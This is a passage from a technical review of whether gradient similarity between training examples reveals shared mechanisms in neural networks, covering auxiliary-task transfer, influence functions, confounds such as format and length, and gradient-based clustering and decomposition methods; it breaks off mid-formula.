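Researchers have also tested gradient similarity in networks that learn several tasks together. Developers often add an auxiliary task to help with a main task, but it can instead worsen performance on the main task, which is known as negative transfer. Studies of this problem compare the tasks' gradients in shared layers, usually during joint training, and don't use pretraining gradients.

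In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed adding the auxiliary task's gradient to the main task's gradient only at training steps where their cosine similarity is zero or higher. The gradients of the same two tasks can align at one point in training and conflict at another. For example, suppose the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, the gradients are −60 and −40, so their cosine is 1 and increasing θ reduces both losses. At θ = 5, the gradients are −10 and 10, so their cosine is −1 and increasing θ reduces the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss.

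Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, this rule still leads to a point where the main loss has zero slope. This holds because adding an auxiliary gradient that has a non-negative cosine with the main gradient never makes the combined step point uphill on the main loss. The proof does not guarantee that the auxiliary task speeds up training, and they give examples in which it slows training down.

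In one of their tests, a network learned to recognise two kinds of image. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two types of multihulled boat, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as a traffic light and a python. Training on dissimilar pairs together reduced accuracy, and the rule restored it only after about 15,000 steps. With similar pairs, where the cosine was higher, the auxiliary task improved accuracy early in training, but all the methods reached about the same final accuracy.

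Another test used handwritten digits, with rotated copies of the images as the auxiliary task. The table gives the error on the original digits in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Rotation of auxiliary images | Main task alone | Both tasks | Both tasks with the cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| 45° | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.10 |
| 90° | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.26 |
| 135° | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
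| 180° | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.21 |

The rule always did better than plain joint training, but for the last three rotations the average error was still slightly higher than with no auxiliary task. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so many of these differences are too small to mean much.

The rule can also reject useful updates. In a simple navigation game, Du and colleagues trained a program partly on rewards and partly by imitating another program, the teacher. When the teacher came from a slightly different version of the game, the rule raised the average score from just over 1 point to about 3. But when the teacher played the game perfectly, the program learned better by adding both gradients at every step, because noise in the gradients sometimes made the cosine negative even though the teacher's guidance was good.

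Du and colleagues caution that if the auxiliary gradient points in exactly the same direction as the main-task gradient, adding it only makes the step longer, as a higher learning rate would. They think an auxiliary task helps mostly through the part of its gradient that does not align with the main task, since this part can build features that become useful later. If they are right, the most similar data may not be the most helpful.

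### Conflict that helps and agreement that harms

Later studies measured how often gradient conflict coincides with harm. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took an image classifier pretrained on photographs and trained it further on several styles of picture. The target task was to classify either paintings or quick drawings, and the other styles together formed the auxiliary task. From the same parameters midway through training, they took single joint steps on both tasks, each with a different weight on the auxiliary task. They compared the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients with the change in performance on validation images.

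Gradient similarity and benefit to the task were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. The model took only one step, so a long training run can't be the only reason for the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues point out that the gradients come from training images, while the benefit is measured on new ones. An update that raises the training loss may still reduce overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new examples.

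To check this, they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting. The penalty can improve results on new images even when its gradient opposes the target task's gradient. They saw a pattern similar to the one with real auxiliary tasks.

The weight on the auxiliary task also matters. For some targets, a small weight improved performance but a larger one reduced it. The cosine at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on the weight, so it can't show at what weight the auxiliary task starts to reduce performance. Jiang and colleagues found that auxiliary data was more likely to do harm when it made the training mix less like the test data.

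Models with the same training loss can differ in accuracy on new data, even early in training. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) split a set of clothing images in half and used one half as the target task. Adding the other half as an auxiliary task improved accuracy on test images, while adding it with scrambled labels reduced accuracy. These differences appeared between models with the same training loss, even when that loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. Predicting training loss perfectly would therefore not reveal which of these models is more accurate on new data.

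Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of conflict by changing the auxiliary tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation, such as a more sharply curved loss. But conflict had little or no correlation with performance on new data, and its effects on optimisation did not predict which auxiliary tasks would help.

Language tasks give a similar result, though the evidence is thinner. In *When Does Aggregating Multiple Skills with Multi-Task Learning Work?*, Ni, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, on six tasks together, including judging the tone of news, classifying numbers and finding causes. They concluded that gradient similarity was not a good measure of how related the tasks were or how well they transferred. Mixing different skills also tended to work better than training only on tasks of the same skill. For example,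 the model classified the tone of headlines with 86.69% accuracy when trained on the two tone tasks and 87.06% when trained on all six, although this gap is well within the variation between runs.

They also observed that transfer can go one way. Training on a task that labels the roles of quantities, dates and places seemed to help the other five tasks. Removing it reduced accuracy at finding causes from 77.80% to 76.53%. But the labelling task's own score fell from 72.66 when trained alone to 69.88 when trained with the others. A symmetric measure such as the cosine can't represent this difference. Many of these changes are again similar in size to the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single pair of numbers.

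### A finer measure of relatedness

These studies may have measured relatedness too crudely by averaging gradients over whole tasks. This concern is strongest late in joint training. At a minimum of the combined loss, the two tasks' average gradients in the shared layers must cancel, so unless both are zero, their cosine is exactly −1, even if each task has greatly helped the other.

A multitask influence function avoids this by scoring individual examples and allowing for the rest of the model to readjust. Suppose two tasks share the parameters θ, and each has its own output layer. Let *a* be the gradient of a training example from task 1 with respect to θ, and *a*₁ its gradient with respect to that task's output layer. For a test example from task 2, the corresponding gradients are *b* and *b*₂. Applying the ordinary influence function to all the parameters at once and then eliminating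 the output layers gives

influence = −*b̃*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ã*

where

*ã* = *a* − *C*₁*H*₁⁻¹*a*₁ and *b̃* = *b* − *C*₂*H*₂⁻¹*b*₂

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are the curvatures of the output layers, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ describe how each output layer interacts with the shared parameters. *S* is the curvature of the shared parameters after both output layers have readjusted. The correction matters because a new example can change both the output layer and the shared layers, and a change in one may require a change in the other.

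This can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose there is one shared parameter and one parameter in task 1's output layer, with *a* = 1, *a*₁ = 2, *C*₁ = 1 and *H*₁ = 1. The corrected gradient is *ã* = 1 − 2 = −1. Suppose also that the test example from task 2 has a gradient of 1 on the shared parameter and 0 on its own output layer, so *b̃* = 1. With *S* = 2, the influence is −1 × ½ × (−1) = 0.5, so giving the training example more weight raises the test example's loss, even though the two gradients on the shared parameter have a cosine of 1.

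Such a score can identify harmful examples within an otherwise useful task, so a developer could remove them and keep the rest. It is also closer to what developers want to know because it uses test examples that the model has not trained on. But the formula estimates the effect of a small change in an example's weight, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing a large part of a dataset. It also predicts loss, and the experiments with Llama-2-7B suggest that a measure can predict loss well without selecting the data that gives the best test results.

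## What makes gradients align when no mechanism is shared?

Two texts can have similar gradients because they end in the same word, share a layout or are both very long, even if the model processes them with different components. These similarities may still help predict changes in loss, but they are false positives when alignment is used to look for shared mechanisms. Each cause has its own remedy, though some remedies can also remove evidence of mechanisms that are shared.

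### The same answer by different routes

Take a tiny network that answers yes or no. Example A switches on neuron 1 and example B switches on neuron 2. Each neuron multiplies an input of 1 by its own weight, *u*₁ or *u*₂. The network adds the neurons' outputs, multiplies the sum by an output weight *v*, and converts the result into a probability of "yes". If all three weights are 1, this probability is 0.731 for both examples. Suppose "yes" is correct both times, so the error is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. The gradients for (*v*, *u*₁, *u*₂) are then

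A: (−0.269, −0.269, 0) and B: (−0.269, 0, −0.269)

The gradients of A and B have a cosine of 1 in the output layer, 0 in the first layer, and 0.5 over the whole network. Yet switching off neuron 1 lowers A's probability to 0.5 and doesn't change B's. If the right answer to B were "no", the cosine would be −1 in the output layer and −0.5 overall, though the two routes would not change.

The overall cosine also depends on the relative size of the weights in each layer. Doubling *u*₁ and *u*₂ and halving *v* doesn't change the network's outputs, but it makes the output weight's gradient four times as large as a neuron's and raises the overall cosine from 0.5 to 0.94.

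In a language model, the output layer's error has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. If two examples have the same correct token and the model makes similar predictions for them, their errors are nearly identical. The cosine similarity of their gradients in this layer is then about equal to that of their final activations, which may be similar only because both make the same token likely.

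Biases are an extreme case because a bias acts like a weight whose activation is always 1, so its gradient is just the error, whatever the text was about. Yeh and colleagues dropped the 102 biases from the influence scores of their news classifier, which had 21,222 parameters besides its word embeddings. When they removed the training examples that these influence scores ranked as most helpful and retrained, the model's score for the right class fell by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.036 when the influence scores included the biases.

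Shared words also affect the score through the input embeddings. A word's input embedding receives a gradient only from texts that contain the word, so only words common to both texts contribute to this part of the score. Many models add the same start and end markers to every text, so even texts with no words in common share some tokens. Sharing a word doesn't guarantee that its gradients align. In one example, the gradients for "not" had a product of 0.34 when both sentences used it as a plain negation, and −0.05 when one of them said "not only".

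Kim and colleagues leave out both the input embeddings and the output table that turns activations into token probabilities. This removes the direct contribution of shared tokens, but they can still contribute indirectly. Backpropagation computes the errors in earlier layers from the output error, so two examples with the same answer token can have similar errors even in much earlier layers. A further check is to change the answer tokens while keeping the questions, for instance by relabelling options A–D as W–Z.

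### Early layers or late ones?

Yeh and colleagues found that average gradient similarity between examples rose with depth in a small convolutional news classifier, from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. They attribute the rise to "shared logic" in the later layers, where many examples use the same weights and their large gradients mostly cancel. A score computed from such a layer makes many examples look influential and distinguishes poorly between them.

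Yeh and colleagues advised using the first layer, which in a language model is the word embeddings. In the removal test, removing examples chosen by first-layer scores lowered the model's score for the right class by 0.077, compared with only 0.016 for examples chosen by last-layer scores. Embedding scores also beat last-layer scores on three text classification tasks with BERT models. They limit their claim about the last layer to networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

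Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the advice on larger models, including Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to eight language classification datasets, fine-tuned the models, and scored each training example against validation examples. They then discarded the worst-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy. Cancellation in a group of layers had little or no correlation with how well that group's scores worked. The embeddings had the least cancellation, but the early and middle attention layers usually gave better results in the larger models.

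Cancellation is a poor guide because opposing gradients can be what distinguishes two examples. Suppose two near-identical film reviews have the same final activations, but one is mislabelled. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, their errors are −0.5 and +0.5, and their gradients cancel completely. The gradient of a similar, correctly labelled validation review still has a cosine of 1 with the correct example's gradient and −1 with the mislabelled one's.

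Yeh and colleagues were right on one point, since the classification head, the last layer in these models, was generally the worst choice when Vitel and Chhabra averaged scores over validation examples. But this result depended on the averaging. When they instead used each validation example's ranking to cast votes for the most harmful training examples, the head's dot-product score on Mistral rose from 12th place to joint first among the combinations of layer and method. On Llama, no combination reliably beat discarding examples at random when scores were averaged.

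Neither study used pretraining data, and finding bad labels is a different task from finding shared components. No single layer is a safe choice for finding shared components. The tiny network shows why one should report the layers separately, since its overall cosine is 0.5 but the cosine is 1 in one layer and 0 in another.

### Format

Gradients from texts with the same format tend to align even when the answer tokens differ. Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and code, in seven answer formats: two kinds of yes-or-no judgement, four sets of labels for multiple-choice options, and JSON, a structured data format. They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosines between gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset.

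Individual gradients are noisy, which pushes the average cosine similarity between two datasets' gradients towards zero. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average by the typical similarity within the datasets. For example, if the average cosine is 0.04 between examples from two datasets and 0.1 between examples within each dataset, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

Gradients from different tasks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4 when the tasks used the same class of format, while gradients from the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity near 0. The same-class pairs included mathematics questions with options A–D and science questions with options 1–4, so shared answer tokens can't be the whole explanation. Same-class pairs were also the more similar ones in eight models from four families, at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards, and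 after post-training. All the examples were fine-tuning-style, with the loss computed only on the answer.

The selections released with LESS show the same preference. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the examples chosen for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the examples chosen for BBH as in the pool.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) comes closer to comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, because it compares sets of questions and answers with sets of generated documents. Question sets from different sources had gradient similarities of at least 0.94, while questions and documents from the same source had similarities of at most 0.26. Each 2,048-token training sequence may have held many questions, and averaging over them would strengthen whatever they had in common. These results suggest that a set of assistant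 conversations might align better with question-and-answer web pages on any subject than with an article on its own subject.

Tasks that share a format may also share a mechanism. For example, a model may have attention heads that match an answer to its option letter, and two multiple-choice tasks could both use them. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task in one format could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in that format and hardly at all in others. Alignment between two multiple-choice sets is therefore a false positive when taken as evidence of a shared skill in mathematics, but it may reflect another shared mechanism.

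Gan and colleagues describe a gradient's direction as a sum of parts:

direction = common part + content + format + interaction of content and format + noise

Averaging gradients over several formats of the same content keeps the part due to content and cancels most of the interaction between content and format. The part common to all gradients remains, as does an average format part that is the same for every task, so one must still subtract both.

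The effect of format on the gradient depends strongly on the task. For each task, Gan and colleagues took the part of the gradient that varied between four formats and compared it with the same part for 12 target tasks. The best match was the same task in all 48 cases, while guessing would be right once in 12. Subtracting a single "JSON direction" from every gradient would therefore leave much of the effect of format in place. Removing the shared format directions from the updates during training also did not make skills carry over to other formats.

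### Subtracting what everything shares

Suppose the average gradient of a large pool is (10, 0, 0), and two examples have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Subtracting the pool's average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Subtracting the average gradient helps less late in pretraining, when that average is close to zero. For example, the first entry might be 10 for half the gradients in the pool and −10 for the other half. The average of that entry is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the entry still determines nearly every cosine similarity. One can instead remove the directions in which gradients vary most, called principal directions.

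*DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) does both. It compares the gradients of candidate training examples, which are long worked solutions, with those of 50 reference problems and solutions for a target such as a mathematics competition. All gradients are taken before the model trains on the candidates, and none come from pretraining documents. For each of five mathematical targets, 50 principal directions accounted for 87–89% of the variation in the candidates' gradients after subtracting the mean. Rankings based only on those directions correctly identified which of the five targets a set of references came from 56% of the time, compared with 71% for rankings based on the remaining directions.

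The improvement in identification led to a smaller improvement in training. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions after fine-tuning on 3,000 solutions. The gradient methods selected theirs from 30,000 candidates whose problems resembled the target's.

| How the solutions were chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 41.38 |
| Similar problems, no gradients | 43.58 |
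| Raw gradient direction | 44.93 |
| Mean subtracted | 45.28 |
| Mean subtracted, 50 directions removed | 45.88 |

Together, the two corrections added 0.95 points, but they didn't help on every test. On one competition, accuracy was 36.9% with raw gradients and 34.6% with both corrections. Lee and colleagues also say they don't know what the removed directions represent. If many of the solutions use the same reasoning circuit, the removed directions could include that circuit's gradient, and the correction would then delete what a study of reuse is meant to detect.

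In their search of pretraining data, Chang and colleagues gave less weight to the directions shared by their factual prompts, instead of removing them. They did this by dividing each direction by the size of the prompts' gradients in it. Suppose a prompt has the gradient (10, 1), where the first entry comes from the wording of the template and the second from the fact. A passage that resembles only the template, with the gradient (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.995 with the prompt, and a passage that concerns only the fact, with the gradient (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.10. Dividing the first entry by 10 makes both cosines 0.71, so the template still counts but no longer outweighs the fact.

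Dividing by the prompts' gradients alone would inflate directions that are rare among them, so Chang and colleagues mixed in the same measurements for the pretraining data. They set the mix so that only about 1,000 of 65,536 directions lost weight because of the prompts. On the Wikipedia sentences, the mixed correction raised their retrieval score to 0.365, from 0.295 with a correction based on training data alone. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. Training on a sentence retrieved with the mixed correction raised the answer's probability by 0.90% on average, only slightly more than the 0.87% with the earlier correction.

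### Length, size and repetition

Cosine similarity made a much larger difference when Chang and colleagues searched the whole pretraining corpus. All three scores in the table also adjust for each parameter's typical gradient size.

| Score | Retrieval score | Rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Cosine | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| Cosine with the correction for common directions | 0.338 | 2.11% |

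Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of a passage's tokens, so longer passages tend to have larger gradients. Without cosines, their search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Using the cosine removes this bias, and in LESS it removes a bias toward short passages.

Cosine similarity doesn't remove the effect of text length on gradient direction. Suppose every token's gradient is a common part of magnitude 1 plus independent noise of magnitude 10. Averaged over 25 tokens, the noise has magnitude 2, and two unrelated texts have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Over 400 tokens, the noise falls to 0.5 and the cosine rises to about 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, even though the longer texts are no more related. Subtracting the common part would bring both cosines to about zero. Comparing texts only with others of similar length would at least keep length from determining the ranking.

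Repeated text can inflate similarity scores even when they are computed with a cosine. When a model wrongly answered "English" to a prompt asking what language "Présent" is in, one of the top passages repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" over and over, followed by lists that included English. The gradients from each repetition point in much the same direction, so they add up, while gradients from varied text partly cancel. Removing repeated lines before scoring is a simple remedy.

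Gradient size is sometimes useful, though. When Lee and colleagues multiplied each solution's alignment by the size of its gradient within the target's directions, average accuracy rose from 45.88% to 46.53%. Someone choosing training data may therefore want examples with large gradients, but there is less reason to favor them when looking for shared components.

### Must the two datasets share inputs?

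*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) argues more broadly that gradient alignment shows how two tasks are related only if they share a good part of their inputs. Fine-tuning and pretraining data rarely do, so if this holds generally, most gradient comparisons between them would be meaningless.

The evidence comes from networks that predict several properties of molecules at once. Zhang and Cheng computed the cosine between two tasks' gradients in the shared layers, and compared it with the correlation between the two properties' measured values. They then reduced the overlap artificially, so that fewer molecules had measurements for both tasks. The agreement between the two measures fell from a correlation of 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. They conclude that alignment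 is unreliable below 30% and reliable above 40%. (They say this experiment used a dataset with 351 pairs of tasks, but the detailed results cover 66.)

Once the model's parameters are fixed, gradients computed on separate samples are independent only in the sense that the samples are drawn independently. The expected gradients for different tasks can still agree or conflict. The proof offered for the rule therefore fails, because this independence doesn't imply that the gradients carry no information about how the tasks are related.

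The cosine between two tasks' gradients can correctly show whether their rules agree even when the tasks have no inputs in common. For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* predicts *wx*. If *w* = 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for an input *x* with label *y* is −*xy*. The first task has the rule *y* = *x* and inputs 1 and 2, so its average gradient is −2.5. The second task has inputs 3 and 4. If its rule is also *y* = *x*, its average gradient is −12.5 and the cosine is 1. If its rule is *y* = −*x*, its average gradient is +12.5 and the cosine is −1.

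Zhang and Cheng's formula for the decline treats gradients on unshared samples as uncorrelated noise, which assumes an answer to the question of whether those gradients align. Even with that assumption, the formula gives a smooth curve with no sharp transition. They acknowledge that the 30% figure is empirical and that they tested it only on molecules.

Label correlation is itself an imperfect measure of relatedness. With less overlap, fewer molecules have both measurements, so the correlation between labels also becomes less certain. Zhang and Cheng estimate that this accounts for half the decline. Labels can also correlate without a shared mechanism, since two properties might both rise with a molecule's size. And when two tasks have the same inputs, the shared layers have the same activations, so the gradient cosine depends mainly on whether the errors agree, which is closely tied to whether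 the labels do. Part of the good match at full overlap therefore comes from the tasks sharing inputs. A test on synthetic tasks with known relationships, which gave a correlation of 0.63, is better evidence that gradients track real relationships between tasks.

The language experiments don't fit the rule. Kim and colleagues found that gradients from benchmarks with different questions aligned consistently when the benchmarks shared a format, but gradients from the same questions in different formats didn't align.

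### Controls for a careful measurement

A narrower version of the objection still holds. When inputs differ, the cosine reflects every other difference between the texts as well as the relation between the tasks. The remedy is to vary those differences deliberately. Suppose a fine-tuning set consists of multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and its average cosines with four kinds of pretraining document are as follows.

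| | Quiz format | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| History | 0.16 | 0.02 |

In the full table, arithmetic adds 0.04 in either format and the quiz format adds 0.14. Someone who measured only the arithmetic quizzes would report 0.20 and might attribute it all to arithmetic. The four groups should also match in length, and the researcher should first remove any document that contains a fine-tuning example word for word, since copies have aligned gradients regardless of the mechanism the model uses.

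Shuffling the answers among the questions is a harder test, because it keeps the format and the answer tokens but breaks the link between question and answer. Gan and colleagues ran this test on the part of the gradient that varies between formats. That part's similarity to its own task was 0.978 with correct answers and 0.971 with shuffled ones, but 0.365 when they corrupted the format instead. A score that barely changes when the answers are shuffled can't be evidence that two texts require the same computation.

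Researchers should report scores separately for each weight matrix, excluding biases and token tables. They should give both raw and corrected scores to show how much of the alignment lay in the directions removed. The scores also need a baseline from unrelated pairs. In Kim and colleagues' 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a class of format, similarity averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03, so 0.4 is large by comparison. The baseline could be far higher for long web documents that have much in common.

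## Do aligned gradients point to shared components?

Under the reuse reading, two examples with similar gradients probably rely on some of the same components. Researchers have built several methods on this assumption and tested some more thoroughly than others by intervening on the model or its training data.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses gradient similarity as a proxy for "mechanistic similarity", meaning that a model makes two predictions with similar internal modules. The paper suggests that a language model's abilities consist of many separate modules, each of which retrieves a fact, runs an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. When a prediction uses one module, the gradient entries for that module may be large and those for irrelevant modules close to zero. Predictions that use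 different modules would then have gradients that barely overlap.

To look for such modules, they used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters besides its embeddings, and 10,000 tokens of held-out text from the same collection as its pretraining data. The model predicted each of these tokens with a loss below 0.1, or a probability above about 90%. They calculated the gradient of each prediction in the trained model and compared all pairs, without using any fine-tuning data. They left out the gradients of the input embeddings, the output table and the normalisation layers. A clustering algorithm then divided the predictions into 400 groups with similar gradients.

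Many but not all of the groups were coherent. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers, so a shared answer can't explain the grouping. Most groups involved a single answer token, but on inspection the model usually seemed to be predicting it for a consistent reason. For example, one group from a model trained on simple children's stories consisted of commas after opening phrases such as "All of a sudden".

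Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a small network that had learned 500 known subtasks. Each subtask was to say whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even, and a separate switch bit indicated which subtask to do. Examples of the same subtask had more similar gradients on average. Some of this similarity comes from the input format, because these examples share an active switch bit and so all change the weights attached to it. The sizes of the groups the method found also didn't match the subtasks' real frequencies. With each doubling of rank, subtask frequency fell to 38% of its previous value, but group size fell only to about 47%.

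Michaud and colleagues place each token in one group, which means assuming that the model uses a single module to predict it. They call this assumption "likely unrealistic". For most tokens, the loss improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several modules contribute. They describe the groups as examples of skills for others to investigate, not as an account of mechanisms, and say the method is neither very principled nor scalable.

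They removed tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, partly because the method had trouble grouping these tokens together. This is awkward for the argument because the induction circuit, which does this kind of copying, is among the best-understood mechanisms in language models. The method may have had trouble because copying can produce any token, so the errors at the output differ from case to case even when the same heads do the copying.

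Michaud and colleagues found coherent groups, which is good evidence that gradients contain information about skills. But they did not ablate or patch any components to test the groups, so the evidence that examples in a group share components is only suggestive.

Another way to group predictions is by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does this for Pythia models and notes that the method would be formally related to gradient clustering if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, meaning roughly that the loss curves in every direction. Large networks have many directions in which the loss hardly changes, so the two methods may produce different groups.

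### Splitting gradients into sparse directions

If several modules contribute to most predictions, it makes more sense to split each gradient into parts than to assign it to a single group. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, a few of which can rebuild the gradient of any example.

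For each example, the researchers pick another example at random, measure how far apart the model's two outputs are, and take the gradient of that distance rather than of the training loss. The two outputs usually differ even when the model is right about both examples, so this gradient need not vanish on tasks the model has mastered.

The method learns two matrices. The first converts a gradient into a score for each subnetwork, and the second rebuilds the gradient from the highest scores. Chrisman and colleagues kept the top 10% of scores in each batch and trained the matrices to reduce the reconstruction error. For example, if the true gradient is (3, 4) and the rebuilt one is (3, 3), the difference between them has a length of 1 and the true gradient has a length of 5, so the error is 20%.

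They tested this on toy networks whose subnetworks they knew in advance.

| What the toy network does | Subnetworks found | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses five inputs into two numbers and restores them | One for each input | 19% |
| Calculates weighted sums of ten inputs | One for each input | 6.4% |
| Squares each of five inputs | One for each input | 32% |

In the second network, weights calculated from the subnetworks matched the true ones closely, with an r² of 0.92. In another network, which had 30 inputs that switched on in groups of five, the method found the groups and left its spare subnetworks unused. The squaring network's large error comes partly from the 10% setting, which allows an average of only half a subnetwork per example when there are five subnetworks.

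Chrisman and colleagues then moved the parameters along one subnetwork's direction. In the first toy network, this mainly changed the outputs for the corresponding input, and a large enough move switched off that subnetwork's computation completely. In the squaring network, large moves also affected other outputs, though much less. These results support the claim that gradients can reveal separable parts of a network. But these networks were easy cases, because their training data ensured that only a few computations were active at a time.

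The evidence from real models is more limited. The researchers split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter story model into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. Many looked interpretable. One mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another mainly affected words such as "head" after "shook his". The researchers did not intervene on the real models' subnetworks, and they acknowledge that the method depends on local gradients remaining a good guide farther from where they are computed.

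### Overlap and alignment

Two examples can change the same parameters in different directions. In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024) therefore measured overlap and alignment separately. Overlap is the extent to which two tasks change the same parameters, and alignment is whether they change them in the same direction. They pretrained three models, with about 27, 70 and 203 million parameters, on Wikipedia and compared gradients from 67 small grammar tasks, but none from pretraining documents.

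Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything". The researchers subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's gradient from the grammatical one's, which cancels much of what comes from shared words and length. They kept only the parameters whose difference exceeded 0.001. On average, this left 5% of the parameters, which accounted for 81% of the gradient's total size.

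Overlap is the number of parameters kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for either. Suppose task A keeps parameters 1, 2 and 3, and task B keeps 2, 3 and 4. The overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. If A's entries for the two shared parameters are (1, 2) and B's are (2, 1), the alignment is 4/5 = 0.8. If B's entries are instead (−2, −1), the alignment is −0.8, but the overlap is still 0.5.

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on each task, for up to 20 steps, and measured how its accuracy on the other tasks changed. In the largest model, these changes had a correlation of 0.69 with alignment, 0.39 with overlap, and 0.46 with the product of the two. Alignment is therefore the better predictor of whether one task will help another. There is more reason to use overlap when looking for shared components, because it also detects tasks that pull the same weights in opposite directions.

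Such conflicts were common. On tasks about irregular word forms, which can be verbs in one sentence and adjectives in another, training on one task nearly always ruined accuracy on the others. The average transfer was −0.97 in the largest model and −0.42 in the smallest, on a scale where −1 means that accuracy fell as far as it could. Tasks about questions and relative clauses formed subgroups whose members helped each other and harmed the rest, so their average transfer was 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Tasks about pronouns such as "himself" had a similar average, 0.03, with much less variation, and seemed to have little effect on one another.

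During pretraining, overlap increased between tasks in general, while alignment increased mainly between tasks that involve the same grammatical rule, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a specific shared mechanism. Weber and colleagues did not disable the shared parameters to see whether the tasks depended on them. They caution that their sentences all come from templates, so the models may have learned quirks of the templates instead of the grammar.

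### Shared components without alignment

In the earlier examples, gradients aligned even though the model used different components. Gradients can also fail to align when the model uses the same components, and one common cause is that the model is already good at the task. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a component of strength *a* raises the log-odds of the right one by 6*a*. At *a* = 1, the probability of the right answer is 0.9975. The derivative of the loss with respect to *a* is −6 × (1 − 0.9975), or about −0.015. Switching the component off would reduce the probability to 0.5, so the model depends on it completely despite the small gradient.

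Now suppose that a fine-tuning example and a pretraining document both use this component, but each also contains something the model predicts badly. In the fine-tuning example it is an unfamiliar layout, which has a derivative of −0.5 for some other weight. In the document it is an unusual name, with a derivative of −0.5 for a third weight. The gradients for the component, the layout weight and the name weight are

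fine-tuning example: (−0.015, −0.5, 0) and document: (−0.015, 0, −0.5)

Their cosine is 0.000225/0.250225, or about 0.0009. Before the component formed, at *a* = 0, the probability was 0.5 and the derivative for *a* was −3, so the cosine was 9/9.25, or about 0.97. The cosine therefore fell from close to 1 to almost 0 as both texts came to rely on the same component.

Michaud and colleagues could still use confidently predicted tokens because each of their examples was a single token, so no badly predicted tokens could outweigh it.

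Two tasks can also have opposing gradients because they need opposite changes to the same component. Suppose a copying head has strength *a* = 1. One kind of text repeats itself exactly, and its loss is (*a* − 1.2)², so slightly stronger copying would help. Another kind repeats itself with small variations, and its loss is (*a* − 0.8)². The derivatives are −0.4 and +0.4, so the cosine is −1. Yet the head is useful for both texts, since switching it off (*a* = 0) raises the first loss from 0.04 to 1.44 and the second from 0.04 to 0.64.

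In a whole model, the score might not show this conflict. If the same change to another weight would help both texts, and each has a derivative of 0.4 for that weight, the gradients become (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4), whose cosine is 0. Measuring overlap as well would show that the two texts change the same weights, but it would not help with the solved task if the component's entries were too small to pass the threshold.

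These cases matter because developers often fine-tune a model on a task it can already partly do. The entity-tracking model, for instance, answered correctly about two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning. The better a pretrained circuit already works, the less of it appears in the gradient, so a low similarity score is least informative when fine-tuning is most likely to reuse the circuit.

### The gradient of a single attention head

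One way around both problems is to stop comparing two losses and measure a component's function directly. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this by changing the influence function in two ways. They restrict the gradients and the curvature to the weights of one attention head, and they replace the loss on a test example with a probe, a score for how well the head does its job. The influence of a training sample is then

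influence = −*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*a*

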